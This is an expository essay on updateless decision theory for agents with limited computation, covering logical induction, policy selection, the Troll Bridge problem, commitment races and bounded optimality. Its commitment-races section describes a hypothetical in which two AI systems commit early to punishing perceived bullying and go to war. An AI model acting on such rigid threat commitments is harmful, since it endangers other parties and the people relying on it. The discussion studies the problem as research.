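The rule that gives *UDT1.01* its name adds up four terms for an action. Causal effects are the action's ordinary consequences for the future. Retrocausal effects are its consequences for the agent's past, through someone who predicted it, as with the driver in the desert. Acausal effects are its consequences for other branches, as with Omega's payment on tails. The fourth term, which Diffractor didn't expect to find, is a correction for cases where an earlier self thought its later self would overlook the special advantages of committing early.

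To understand the correction, consider when an agent should leave a decision until later. Suppose two actions each look worth 5 now, but the agent expects to learn which one is worth 8 and which is worth 2. Waiting is then worth 8, because the agent can pick the better action. In general, waiting is at least as good as choosing now if the agent expects its later estimate of each action to be, on average, no lower than the value of choosing that action now. This condition fails if a rival would back down on seeing a signed pledge but can't work out what an agent without a pledge will do. Pledging now to act tough is then worth more than deciding to act tough later. The condition can also fail if the agent expects to misjudge the actions later.

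The agent evaluates each term using the beliefs of a particular self. For causal effects, it uses its present beliefs. For retrocausal effects, it uses the beliefs of the past self whose prospects depended on the prediction. Once the hitchhiker is in town, for example, he is certain that he got the ride, so by his present beliefs paying could no longer influence it. For acausal effects, the agent uses the beliefs of the latest self that did not yet know which branch would occur, because an even earlier self would have preferred to wait for more information, and a self on another branch never had the power to commit this one.

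These terms are weights in a sum, so the agent can break an earlier commitment if enough is at stake. Suppose that, on heads, the agent needs its $10 for medicine worth $500 to it. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth half of $100, or $50. The $500 loss from paying on heads is also weighted by one half, so it counts as $250, and the agent refuses. An agent with a fixed rule of always paying would still pay.

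If influences are small almost everywhere, the causal term determines nearly every decision. An agent could then plan from its current belief state with a method such as POMCP, and add a correction only to actions that someone may have predicted. This would quantify the test suggested earlier for when an agent should consult its coarse commitments.

The agent still has to learn how large the influences are. Over many rounds with Omega, it could notice that it gets paid on tails more often in periods when it has been paying on heads. An agent that meets Omega only once has no such evidence and must rely on its prior, which already contained the enormous table.

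The proposal is also unfinished. Diffractor considers the assumptions behind the rule's claim of optimality worryingly strong, and could not simply use logical induction to supply the beliefs the rule needs. The plan was for ten posts, with an algorithm in the eighth, but in December 2025 the sequence's page listed only five. Diffractor has since been first author of *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. That paper takes a general theory of how much a learner must lose while learning and extends it to the infra-Bayesian setting, where the agent plans for the worst of many possible worlds, but it does not supply the missing algorithm.

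## Choosing a policy before the thinking is done

To use Diffractor's rule, an agent has to calculate estimates of how much each response affects its other prospects. The results are new information to the agent, like the outcome of a coin flip. An updateless agent should decide how to respond to new information before receiving it, but one with limited computing power can't choose a good policy without calculating first, so it learns while it plans.

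### Uncertainty about calculations

Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks the reader for the 10^100th digit of pi. The definition of pi determines the digit, but someone who can't work it out can reasonably give each of the ten possibilities a probability of one tenth. This is logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about something that already follows from what one knows. Most theories of rational choice leave it out. They assume that an agent can carry out every relevant calculation, as Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) note in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*.

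Omega can use such a digit in place of a coin by picking a distant digit of pi without knowing its value and treating even as heads and odd as tails. Before anyone calculates the digit, a policy of paying is worth $45, as with the coin. An agent that has found the digit to be even knows that the odd branch was never possible, so by its present beliefs paying loses $10 and gains nothing. The same holds under a prior that already contains every mathematical fact, so paying is worth $45 only by the beliefs of an agent that hasn't done the calculation yet.

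*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) gives one account of such beliefs, treating probabilities as prices in a market. A contract on a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price is the agent's current probability for the statement. The traders are computer programs that run in polynomial time. A logical inductor is a series of prices that no such trader can exploit, where exploiting means making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. To find these prices, the algorithm merges the traders into one "supertrader", adds more of them each day, and looks for prices at which the supertrader would make no trades.

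*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains why the prices come to reflect patterns in mathematics. If every statement in a long series turned out to be true and the prices stayed at 50 cents, a trader that noticed the pattern could double its money on each one. But the guarantee applies to the long run, and the prices on any early day may be inaccurate.

### Thinking briefly, then choosing

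In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (2017) proposes that an agent use two sets of beliefs. Suppose it has time to run a logical inductor for n steps. It first runs the inductor for a much smaller number of steps, f(n), and uses these early beliefs to choose a policy. A policy here is a program that takes the later beliefs as its input and returns an action. The agent then runs the inductor for all n steps and does what the program prescribes. In symbols,

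π* = argmax_π E_f(n)[u | π* = π]

action = π*(P_n)

where E_f(n) is the expected value under the early beliefs and P_n stands for the later ones. The first line is UDT 1.1 with the early beliefs as the prior. One available program takes whichever action P_n rates highest, which amounts to updating on everything. Another uses P_n for most purposes but pays Omega whatever P_n implies about the digit.

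The agent can't consider every program at once, because its early beliefs about most of them would be inaccurate and the program with the highest estimate would probably be one it had overestimated. Demski therefore lets the list of programs grow slowly as n increases. If the growth is slow enough, a trader can profit by betting that the top-rated programs are overrated, and this corrects the estimates. The agent also occasionally tries a program at random. Otherwise it might believe that taking $10 instead of $5 leads to disaster, always take the $5, and never find out that it was wrong.

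Suppose the agent has a million steps, f(n) is 1,000, and calculating Omega's digit takes 10,000 steps. After 1,000 steps the agent still thinks even and odd are equally likely, so it chooses to pay. After a million steps it knows the digit is even, and it pays anyway. If f(n) were 100,000, it would know the digit before choosing a policy and would refuse.

The same method helps with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can out-think the predictor. Suppose the predictor has 50,000 steps and the agent has a million. The agent can work out the prediction before it chooses, so the contents of the closed box look fixed and it takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves the closed box empty, so the agent gets only $1,000. An agent that chooses its policy after 1,000 steps can't yet work out the prediction, but the predictor can repeat those 1,000 steps and see which policy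 results. Its early beliefs therefore favor taking only the closed box, and it gets $1 million.

The best policy also depends on how the predictor uses its estimate to fill the box. If it fills the box whenever it is at least 95 percent sure that the agent will leave the $1,000, the agent should leave it only slightly more than 95 percent of the time, which earns almost $50 more on average than always leaving it. If the predictor fills the box in proportion to its confidence, the agent loses $10,000 and gains $10 on average for each percentage point by which it raises its chance of taking the $1,000, so it should always leave the $1,000.

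Sometimes an agent can't choose a policy early enough. Demski imagines a creator who inspects an agent's code and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never having existed. Once it knows it exists, it has no reason to plant. Policy selection solves the problem only if the agent chooses before it can infer its own existence, which it can't do if its early beliefs include facts about itself or data from its senses.

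### The troll under the bridge

Demski thought that policy selection fails on the following problem for any choice of f. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 1, or stay put, which is worth 0.5. If the agent crosses only as a random experiment, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

An agent that starts out doubting that the bridge is safe crosses only as an experiment, and each experiment ends in an explosion that confirms its doubts. An agent that starts out confident can still reason its way into staying, because of Löb's theorem. If a logical system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. Let the statement be that crossing blows up the bridge. An agent that had a proof of this would expect no benefit from crossing and would cross only as an experiment, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. So if the statement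 has a proof, it is true. The agent can follow this reasoning too, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing blows up the bridge, and it stays.

In a later post, *Troll Bridge*, Demski credits these results to Sam Eisenstat. He explains that an agent using logical induction may cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop. A smaller f(n) only delays this, because f(n) has to keep growing and the early beliefs will eventually reflect the proof.

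Demski had not checked his 2017 argument in detail, and *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) qualifies it. In a standard logical inductor, a trader that sees a proof can bet on it almost without limit because it can't lose, so the price follows the proof. The post limits how much each trader can bet at once. A trader with enough money can then keep the price of a safe crossing high, so a proof of disaster would not convince the agent. This blocks the step from "has a proof" to "is true", and the proof never appears. The modified market is no longer a logical inductor, although it keeps the properties proved in the original paper. The post calls the solution "horribly hacky" and leaves one step unproved. If the solution works, the troll problem comes from how an agent treats proofs about its own behavior, and a better market could remove it without changing the rest of policy selection.

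### Choosing a program and a time

Dai had made a similar proposal, UDT 2, in a January 2011 mailing-list message, which he later reposted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. His example is a prisoner's dilemma between agent A, which has 10^100 steps to decide, and agent B, which has vastly more. While deciding, B is likely to simulate A and learn A's choice. That choice then looks fixed to B, so B defects.

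Dai thought that A should turn itself into a program K, which simulates the original A and B and cooperates only if both turn themselves into K within a time limit. If B works out what A has done, it sees that A will defect unless B becomes K too. With the payoffs used earlier, B gets 2 by becoming K and at most 1 otherwise, even if it has already simulated A.

In UDT 2, the agent therefore chooses among programs it could become, instead of among tables of responses as in UDT 1.1, and it counts the effects of the time it spends choosing. That time can matter by itself, as in another of Dai's examples. Omega simulates the agent for 10^100 steps and fills the closed box only if the simulation has chosen that box alone by then. An agent that thinks for longer finds the box empty, whatever it decides.

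Dai imagined a module that keeps refining the agent's estimates. The agent periodically interrupts it, reads its estimate of the expected utility of becoming each possible program at that moment, and becomes the one with the highest estimate. One option is to let the module run for another period, and the agent chooses this unless it expects the delay to lose more utility than the extra computation would gain.

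Both estimates come from early beliefs. If the agent underestimates how much it still has to learn, it commits too soon. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski writes that early beliefs would at least have to be accurate about how poor they are, and logical induction doesn't guarantee this. He considers policy selection similar to UDT 2, since a program chosen at f(n) may itself have the agent wait. But he could define policy selection precisely, whereas Dai left UDT 2 informal and was "not very happy with it".

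### Observations that the table leaves out

Diffractor calls an observation plannable if the agent could write down its response in advance, as in a table of histories and actions. An unplanned observation is one that the agent reacts to without such an entry. To fill in the table, an agent might have to calculate how its decisions in wartime affect the chance of war. A different result would have led to a different table, so the agent has responded to the result of its calculation as if it were an observation, but the table has no entry for that response.

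In policy selection, everything the inductor does before f(n) is unplanned, and the policy covers only what comes later. The table could include the early results as well, but it would be much larger. The ten-step problem with two observations per step has 1,023 histories. If the agent also calculates one number before each action and rounds it to one of ten values, the table needs about 5.4 trillion entries. To fill them in, the agent would have to work out the value of each action for every number it might have calculated, such as 0.03 or −0.02. Those calculations produce further results that the table doesn't cover, so the agent never reaches a table that includes all its own thinking. Assuming a locally affine environment doesn't help, because the agent still has to calculate the influences.

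Diffractor settles for a weaker requirement. In every plannable situation, the agent's way of using its own thoughts should do at least as well as ignoring them and taking an action fixed in advance.

*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* describes this difficulty as a problem of trust. An agent planning for future observations can hand control to a simple policy that it understands, but an agent planning for future thoughts must hand control to a later self that knows more mathematics and whose reasoning it can't check.

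### Racing to commit

Thinking can also be risky when other agents are deciding at the same time. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other. Suppose that if only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both swerve, both get 0, and if they crash, both lose 10. A driver who commits early to going straight beats one who reacts, because the second driver sees the commitment and swerves. For a driver who can't see the other's choice, going straight is better than swerving if the chance that the other driver swerves is above 90 percent.

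Suppose every driver either commits in advance or reacts, and two drivers who react both swerve. Committing then does better than reacting as long as fewer than one driver in ten has committed. At exactly one in ten, both kinds of driver average −0.1, and one meeting in a hundred ends in a crash. If nobody committed, everyone would average 0.

In the 2019 essay, Demski argues that two updateless agents have trouble in such games. Each wants to set its policy first, so that the other has to respond to it. Choosing a whole policy is harder than choosing one action, and each agent tries to do it in less time and with less knowledge. He calls the result a "race to make the most uninformed decision". An updateless agent can coordinate with its other selves because they share a prior, but two different agents have no reason to start from the same one.

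*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) generalizes this to all agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such agents make threats when they expect others to give in, and they give in to those who have already committed. An agent is worse off for learning of a rival's commitment, so each has a reason to commit before learning much about the other. Becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once.

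In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems each resolve, after a little thought, to punish anyone who bullies them. Their ideas of a fair bargain differ slightly, so when they meet years later, each sees the other's reasonable demand as bullying and they go to war. Kokotajlo isn't certain the problem is a big one. He says he resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and is glad he couldn't actually bind himself.

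Later writers disagree about how serious this is. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) can easily solve the problem. In the discussion of his essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), the researcher Martín Soto doubts that greater intelligence is enough. A more intelligent agent finds it easier to beat a human at Go, but not to beat a copy of itself. Soto thinks bargaining is more like playing against the copy, because smarter agents find better ways both to cooperate and to take a little more than their share.

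*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, starts with two AI systems that have each committed to demanding 60 percent of something before seeing the other's demand. It studies changes to how agents bargain that make them all better off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, two sides could agree to replace a war with a less destructive contest that has the same odds and the same prize, and go on bargaining as if the war were still possible. Such a change reduces the harm from committing too early, though it doesn't settle when an agent should commit. The agenda also covers when each side would have an incentive to agree to such a change.

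### Which thoughts to act on

Soto's main argument is that even a single piece of information presents a trade-off. An agent that lets its action depend on the information can choose a better response, but others may exploit this dependence, as a blackmailer exploits an agent whose response depends on whether the virus is already out. Which effect is larger depends on what the agent believes, and it has to decide before it knows much. So agents with different priors will make different decisions about what to ignore, and they may end up in conflict.

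Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents have no reason to avoid information, because they respond to it as their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, and clarified that the trade-off lies in letting one's actions depend on information, not in receiving it. Yudkowsky's point is right for an agent that already has a good prior and knows what its past self would have wanted, but it leaves open how much thinking that past self should have done.

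Another participant suggested updating on calculations but not on observations. Demski had leaned the same way in 2019, though he was uneasy about treating the two so differently. An agent that follows this rule never has a reason to avoid thinking, so it has much less reason to race to commit. It refuses to pay when Omega uses a digit that it has calculated, and the participant accepted that loss. But it would also take both boxes whenever it could calculate the prediction, and so get $1,000 instead of $1 million. Soto replied that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of information, since someone who reads a digit of pi off a screen has both made an observation and learned the result of a calculation. He also doubted that all other agents would give up the advantage of committing before they think.

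Defenders of updateless choice can also reply that the agent doesn't have to stick with its first policy. It can always judge policies by expected utility under its prior, keep looking for ones that score higher, and act at each moment on the best it has found. It will update wherever updating scores best, so by its own standard it should do at least as well as an agent that always updates.

This works for a physical coin, because the prior probability of tails stays at one half however long the agent thinks. It works less well for a digit of pi, because thinking also improves the agent's estimate of each policy's score. Once the agent has calculated that the digit is even, its best estimate for paying is −$10. To keep valuing the policy at $45, it has to leave the digit out of the scoring and then decide which other results to leave out, which is the same problem as choosing f. An improved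 policy may also come too late if a predictor or a rival has already responded to the old one.

### When to stop and choose

Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because it offers no guidance on how to choose f. The agent should choose its policy after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns anything it would do better to ignore. In a comment on the 2017 post, Richard Ngo asked whether the agent could use still earlier beliefs, from step f(f(n)), to decide how to use the beliefs from step f(n). Soto answered that an extra stage protects better against harmful information but gives more influence to the earliest and least sensible beliefs.

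A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Suppose an agent that chooses its policy after t steps loses 9/√t dollars per problem because its beliefs are still poor. Suppose also that one problem in ten is Omega's offer with a calculated digit, and that the digits are spread evenly in difficulty between 0 and a million steps. The agent loses $45 whenever it has calculated the digit before choosing, which costs it 0.1 × 45 × t/1,000,000 dollars per problem on average. The total loss is

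9/√t + 0.0000045t

This is smallest at t = 10,000, where it is about 13.5 cents. If only one problem in 10,000 is of this kind, the best t is a million, so the agent should think for as long as the hardest digit takes. The best time to choose therefore depends on how common such problems are, how hard the digits are and how fast the agent's beliefs improve, and the agent has to estimate all of these before it chooses.

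Soto considers the problem unsolvable in general, because an agent can know which information to ignore only if it has thought about it or has a lucky prior. Demski expected that something formal could be said about good choices of f, but doubted that a principled rule exists. A theorem could still settle the matter for a restricted class of worlds. It would have to give a rule for choosing f that the agent can follow without knowing the answer in advance, and show that the agent's average loss relative to the best f in hindsight shrinks toward zero. Diffractor has worked on results of this type, which assume that the agent will encounter little information that is harmful to learn.

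Experiments could test whether real problems satisfy that assumption. Soto thinks it very likely that almost all deliberation is mostly safe in practice, even though no general rule guarantees it. Researchers could have programs bargain under time limits, vary how long each program thinks before it fixes a policy, and record what it earns against rivals that can predict it. If earnings kept rising with thinking time, agents would have little reason to commit early. If they peaked and then fell, the peak would show how long to think, at least against rivals of that kind.

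## Whether intractability counts against updateless choice as a standard

No agent with limited computing power can be sure of finding the best policy, or of choosing one at the best moment. One could argue from this that updateless choice is the wrong standard, because a standard of rational choice must be one that an agent can follow, and no bounded agent can find the best whole policy. Rationality therefore could not consist in acting as that policy prescribes. John Pollock came close to this argument when he dismissed choosing among universal plans as far beyond any real agent. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise.

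### A standard and a method

Philosophers had already debated a similar argument in ethics. Act utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences, and critics objected that nobody has time to work out all the consequences before acting. Eugene Bales replied in 1971 that the theory explains what makes acts right and doesn't have to be a method for choosing them. A utilitarian can follow rules of thumb, if that leads to better results than calculating, and still think that consequences determine which acts are right.

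A standard that an agent can't fully meet can still help it compare the options it has. A driver planning a round trip through twenty towns has about 6 × 10^16 possible routes and may never find the shortest, but can measure two routes and take the shorter one. Similarly, an agent with a simulator of its world, including any predictors in it, can run a policy 10,000 times and average the payoffs. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the standard error is at most 0.005, however many histories the policy covers. The agent can compare fifty candidate policies this way without knowing whether a better one exists.

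The philosopher Holly Smith has long argued that a moral theory should guide decisions as well as give an account of rightness, and that it can't guide people who are unable to tell which act it favors. In her book *Making Morality Work* (2018), she considers keeping the theory as an account of rightness and adding simpler rules for people who can't apply it directly. Updateless theorists do something similar when they keep ex ante value as the standard and look for rules an agent could use, such as Diffractor's. But working out which rules best serve the standard may be as hard as applying it.

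Bales's distinction also protects updateless choice less well than it protects utilitarianism. Decision theory already allows for ignorance, since someone who carries an umbrella on a day that turns out dry may have chosen rationally. UDT 1.1 allows for ignorance of the weather but not of arithmetic, because its standard is the policy that a perfect calculator with the same prior would choose. Its defenders need a reason for treating the two kinds of ignorance differently. So do defenders of standard expected utility theory, which also assumes that the agent has done every relevant calculation.

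### What an agent cannot do

The claim that no bounded agent can find the best policy is true only in a limited sense. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, points out that computational limits apply to a rule for choosing, not to any single choice. For any one problem, or any finite list of problems, some fast program gives the best answers because they are already written into it.

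The hardness results are therefore about whole classes of problems, and in some problems, such as counterfactual mugging, the best policy is easy to find. The argument works only if an agent must be able to follow a standard in every problem it might face, and the usual theories of rational choice don't meet that requirement either.

### Updating is also hard

An agent that updates has to work out how probable things are given what it has observed. Computer scientists often represent its beliefs as a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each event to the events that depend directly on it. A table for each event gives its probability for every combination of the events it depends on. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities from such a network is NP-hard, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating them is also NP-hard. CNRS's *Computational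 complexity of Bayesian inference* lists both results and concludes that the only solution is to simplify the problem.

The difficulty of exact calculation can be seen with logical formulas. Suppose fair coin flips set each of a formula's 300 variables to true or false. One event for each clause happens if the flips make that clause true, and a final event happens if every clause is true. The final event has a probability above zero exactly when some setting of the variables satisfies the formula. So a fast method for calculating its probability would also decide whether the formula can be satisfied.

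Rough estimates don't avoid the difficulty. Suppose a method always gave an answer within 0.49 of the true probability. An agent could update on every clause being true and ask for the probability that the first variable is true. If the answer is at least 0.5, the true probability is at least 0.01, so some satisfying setting makes that variable true. If the answer is lower, some satisfying setting makes it false. The agent fixes the variable accordingly and asks about the next one. After 300 questions it has a setting that satisfies the formula if any setting does, and it can easily check whether this one does. So unless P equals NP, no efficient method can guarantee an error of at most 0.49, although always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5.

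These are worst cases. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* notes that some algorithms take less than exponential time on certain classes of network. But some algorithms for finding the best policy also take less than exponential time on certain classes of problem.

In one respect, updating is harder than evaluating a policy in advance. An agent can estimate a policy's ex ante value by simulating the world forward from the start. To estimate what follows from a one-in-a-billion observation, it would have to discard nearly all of those simulations. It could use cleverer methods, but by Dagum and Luby's result, none is efficient in every case.

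A critic of updateless choice could reply that finding the best policy is often much harder than updating a belief. When the whole decision tree is written out, an agent can update in polynomial time, but finding the best policy is still NP-hard if branches interact. This difference is one of degree, however, and the critic would have to explain why a standard may require an NP-hard calculation of the agent's beliefs but not of its policy.

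### Expected utility

Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018) accept that the argument also counts against the usual theory in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*. Savage's axioms require a person to be able to rank all the available acts. In one of the paper's examples, a person chooses from ten items of different values and weights and can carry a total weight of 265. There are 1,024 possible selections. Taking the items with the most value per unit of weight until no more fit gives a selection worth 322, but the best is worth 375. This is an instance of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

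Economists often reply that people need only act as if they maximized expected utility, whatever goes on in their heads. Bossaerts and colleagues answer that someone whose choices always match the solutions to a problem has solved it, so the problem wasn't intractable. In their experiment, about 77 percent of participants solved the easiest knapsack problems and about 7 percent solved the hardest.

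They add that approximating the best choice is often as hard as finding it, which is true of many problems but not of the knapsack problem. Sartaj Sahni's algorithm, which they use to grade the difficulty of their problems, can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value, such as 99 percent, in polynomial time. Their example therefore shows that exact maximization can be infeasible, but not that a person must do badly.

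They also argue that Bayesian learning can be a poor way to reduce uncertainty about a calculation. In their example, only 82 selections fill the knapsack as far as possible. Someone who draws selections at random and adjusts beliefs after each draw may see the same one many times, while someone who lists all 82 is certain to find the best. So updating isn't always the best way to use limited time, even for an agent that can do it.

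### What a time limit adds to the axioms

Camara describes more exactly what an agent can do if it must satisfy the axioms of expected utility and choose in a reasonable time. The agent makes n decisions at once, such as which version of each of n investments to buy. The description of its options grows in proportion to n, but with two versions of each investment there are 2^n combinations. Camara calls a choice rule rational if it always maximizes expected utility for some continuous utility function, and tractable if it takes polynomial time.

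Suppose the agent doesn't care which investment its income comes from. Camara proves that, if P differs from NP, its choices can be both rational and tractable only if its utility has the form

u(x) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + ... + f(xₙ)

where x₁ to xₙ are the incomes from the n investments. An agent with this utility function can make each decision by itself. But an investor who cares only about total income can have such a function only if she is neutral about risk. For almost any other attitude to risk, maximizing expected utility is intractable, even though she never has to update on anything.

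A more general theorem, which relies on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, allows some interaction between decisions. For example, whether a person needs sunscreen or a winter coat depends on where she lives. She can work out the best purchases for each possible home and then choose the home. This method works as long as the interactions are sparse enough.

Similarly, the best policy can be built branch by branch only if the value of each response does not depend on the others. The comparison is only an analogy, because Camara's theorems are about decisions an agent makes together, not branches of a tree. But in both cases interaction between choices makes the problem hard, and it can arise in an agent's ordinary finances as well as in dealings with Omega.

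Camara then asks whether an agent with limited time should follow the axioms. Suppose there are 100 equally likely states of the economy, and an investor can buy each of 98 assets in one of two versions. One version pays $1 in a single state in which no other asset pays. The other pays $1 in either of two states, which are the same for all the assets. Her utility is the square root of her total income.

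An investor who judges each asset alone prefers the second version of every asset, because it pays twice as often. She then receives $98 in two states and nothing otherwise, for an expected utility of 0.02 × √98, or about 0.2. If she buys the second version of one asset and the first version of the rest, she receives $1 in 99 of the 100 states, for an expected utility of 0.99. With 9,998 assets and 10,000 states, judging each asset alone would give about 2 percent of the best expected utility.

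A simple rule does much better. The investor goes through the assets in order and picks whichever version adds more to what she has already bought, ignoring those still to come. The shared version of the first asset adds 0.02 and the other adds 0.01, so she takes the shared one. A second shared version would add only 0.02 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.008, so she takes the other version of every remaining asset, which here gives the best possible result.

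Camara proves that this rule gives at least half of the best expected utility if the investor always prefers more income and each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. But the rule violates the axioms because it gives earlier assets absolute priority over later ones. For many utility functions, including the square root, no tractable rule that obeys the axioms can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best value as the number of decisions grows. Camara also shows that for any such rule, there is a tractable rule that breaks the axioms but does at least as well in every case and better in some. It runs both the axiom-obeying rule and the rule described above, then takes the better result.

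The proofs concern worst cases, which may rarely arise. Camara addresses this objection in *Tractable Choice* by imagining a method that takes a minute on 99 percent of problems and a year on the rest. An agent could sensibly stop after a minute and settle for something worse on the hard 1 percent, but the usual definition of rationality requires the best choice every time. Camara concludes that the definition needs to be more flexible. An updateless theorist could ask for the same flexibility, since an agent might follow the best policy when it can find it within a minute and update otherwise.

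Intractability counts against any standard that requires exact maximization when decisions interact, including the one updateful agents usually try to meet, so it gives no special reason to reject updateless choice.

A further objection to judging an agent by how it would choose in other situations is that choices from menus it never faces can't affect its utility, a point that *High-Dimensional Decision Theory* (Camara 2020) credits to the economist Charles Manski. If so, it doesn't matter whether those choices are consistent with the ones it makes. Updateless theorists can agree in ordinary cases, but when a predictor is involved, what the agent would have done elsewhere does affect its utility, so Manski's reason for ignoring those choices no longer applies.

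### Whether coming closer helps

When no agent can meet a standard, coming closer to it doesn't always make an agent do better. In a 1956 paper, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting the others may make things worse. Economists call this the theory of the second best.

In the button problem, for example, the best policy is to press green on both tries, which earns $10. An agent that presses red and then green follows this policy on one try and earns nothing, while an agent that presses red on both tries never follows it but earns $5.

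In counterfactual mugging, the way the predictor responds also matters. Suppose an agent pays Omega $10 on heads with probability p, and Omega pays the agent $100 on tails with the same probability. The policy is then worth 45p dollars on average, so raising p always helps. But suppose Omega pays only agents that would pay at least 95 percent of the time. An agent that pays 90 percent of the time then loses $4.50 on average and gains nothing, which is worse than never paying.

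In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), the philosopher Julia Staffel argues that people who can't have perfectly coherent probabilities still benefit from approximating coherence more closely, if they do it in the right way. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 0.6 and dry weather 0.6. A bookmaker could sell her a $1 bet on each for 60 cents, and she would lose 20 cents whatever happened. If she lowers both probabilities to 0.55, she can lose only 10 cents this way. Her beliefs also become more accurate, since the sum of her squared errors falls from 0.52 to 0.505 whether or not it rains.

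Not every way of becoming coherent is safe. If she became certain of rain, her probabilities would be coherent, but on a dry day her squared errors would add up to 2. Still, there is a direction of change that improves her probabilities whatever the truth is. Policies sometimes have such a direction too, for example when the payoff is concave, so that every improvement leads toward the best policy. The button problem has none, because an agent that starts near red on both tries has to accept a loss before it can gain.

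So an agent should aim for a policy with a high ex ante value, which need not resemble the best policy. Such a policy may lack the ideal's other advantages. The stability theorems assume that the agent maximizes exactly, so an agent that only approximately maximizes might still want to rewrite itself.

### The best program for a machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard that takes computing power into account. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), they define an agent as bounded optimal if its program does at least as well as any other program that could run on the same machine. In symbols,

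l* = argmax_l V(l, M, E, U)

where l ranges over the programs that the machine M can run, and V is the expected utility, measured by U, that M achieves with program l in the class of environments E. The time the program spends thinking counts automatically, because a program that thinks too long acts too late.

This standard keeps the main feature of updateless choice. It ranks programs by their average performance over the environments, before the agent has observed anything. It does not require the program to calculate expected utilities, update, or follow any other particular method. If the environments include predictors that examine the program, the best program may be one that pays Omega.

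Suppose an updating program earns $10 on each ordinary problem and nothing on problems that involve Omega. A second program checks for predictors before it acts. The check takes time and reduces its earnings on ordinary problems to $9.90, but because it is disposed to pay when Omega asks for money, it earns an average of $45 on each problem that involves Omega. If one problem in 100 involves Omega, the second program averages about $10.25 per problem and the updating program $9.90. If only one in 1,000 does, the second program averages about $9.94 and the updating program $9.99. The two earn the same when about one problem in 450 involves Omega. A third program that tried to compare every policy might never finish its first calculation, and so earn nothing.

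So bounded optimality can favor an updating program, but for a reason that an updateless theorist would accept. In one sense, bounded optimality meets the demand that an agent be able to follow its standard, since by definition some program on the machine achieves it. But that doesn't mean anyone can find that program. With L bits of memory there are up to 2^L programs to compare, and a designer also has to specify which environments to expect.

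Russell and Subramanian describe a class of agent designs for which one can find the best configuration efficiently, and they consider how an agent might learn it from experience. They also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which requires a program to match every rival on all sufficiently hard problems but lets it use a machine that is faster by some fixed factor, so small differences in speed don't matter.

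The distinction between a standard and a method therefore applies to bounded optimality too. Designers can use it as a standard to compare the programs they have, but can rarely be certain they have found the best one.

### Objections that would remain with unlimited computing

Several well-known objections to updateless choice do not depend on how much computation it requires. Schwarz raises some of them against Yudkowsky and Soares's version in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a post based on a referee report. In one case, a blackmailer will reveal an indiscretion that would ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts people's responses very reliably but not perfectly, and you will never face such a choice again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory recommends refusing, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed.

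There are only two policies to compare here, so faster computation would not settle the matter. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, and the blackmailer always targets people who would pay and sometimes targets others by mistake. Paying then costs $1 on average, and refusing is better only if the chance of a mistake is below one in a million. Updateless choice therefore conflicts with common sense only when mistakes are rarer than that, and Schwarz admits that neither side can then prove its judgment from neutral premises.

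Yudkowsky and Soares argue that agents who follow their theory end up better off. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success. Those who pay do better among people already being blackmailed, but those known to refuse may do better among people in general because they are blackmailed less. He would compare theories across many decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them, though he grants that he can't prove this test is the right one.

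One could instead ask which decision theory an engineer should build into an agent. Schwarz thinks this is a reasonable question but doubts that the answer is always an updateless theory, since someone might punish agents for being updateless. The engineer could also change what the agent wants. An agent that would rather ruin a blackmailer than submit refuses to pay even if it considers only the effects of its acts. This change takes almost no computation, although such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

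Another of his cases concerns whether to have children. You know that having them would make you miserable, but you value even a miserable life. There is an 80 percent chance that your father used the same decision theory when he faced the same choice. Suppose life is worth 100 to you without children and 30 with them, and never existing is worth 0. If the theory recommended having no children, you would have a 20 percent chance of existing, and your expected utility would be 20. If it recommended having them, your expected utility would be 30, so it recommends having them. But you already exist, and would be better off without them.

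A more technical objection becomes stronger as the agent's computing power increases. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent has to imagine that a mathematical function gives a different output from the one it actually gives. Any statement follows from a mathematical falsehood, so it is unclear what the agent should conclude. Schwarz says there is no good model of how to suppose the impossible. An agent that can't yet calculate its own output can at least treat either output as possible, but one with unlimited computing power would already know the output.

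Schwarz also asks whether an agent that imagines a different output in one problem should hold its outputs in other problems fixed. Choosing a whole policy avoids this question, because a policy specifies every output. It leaves open how to imagine the agent following a policy that it does not follow.

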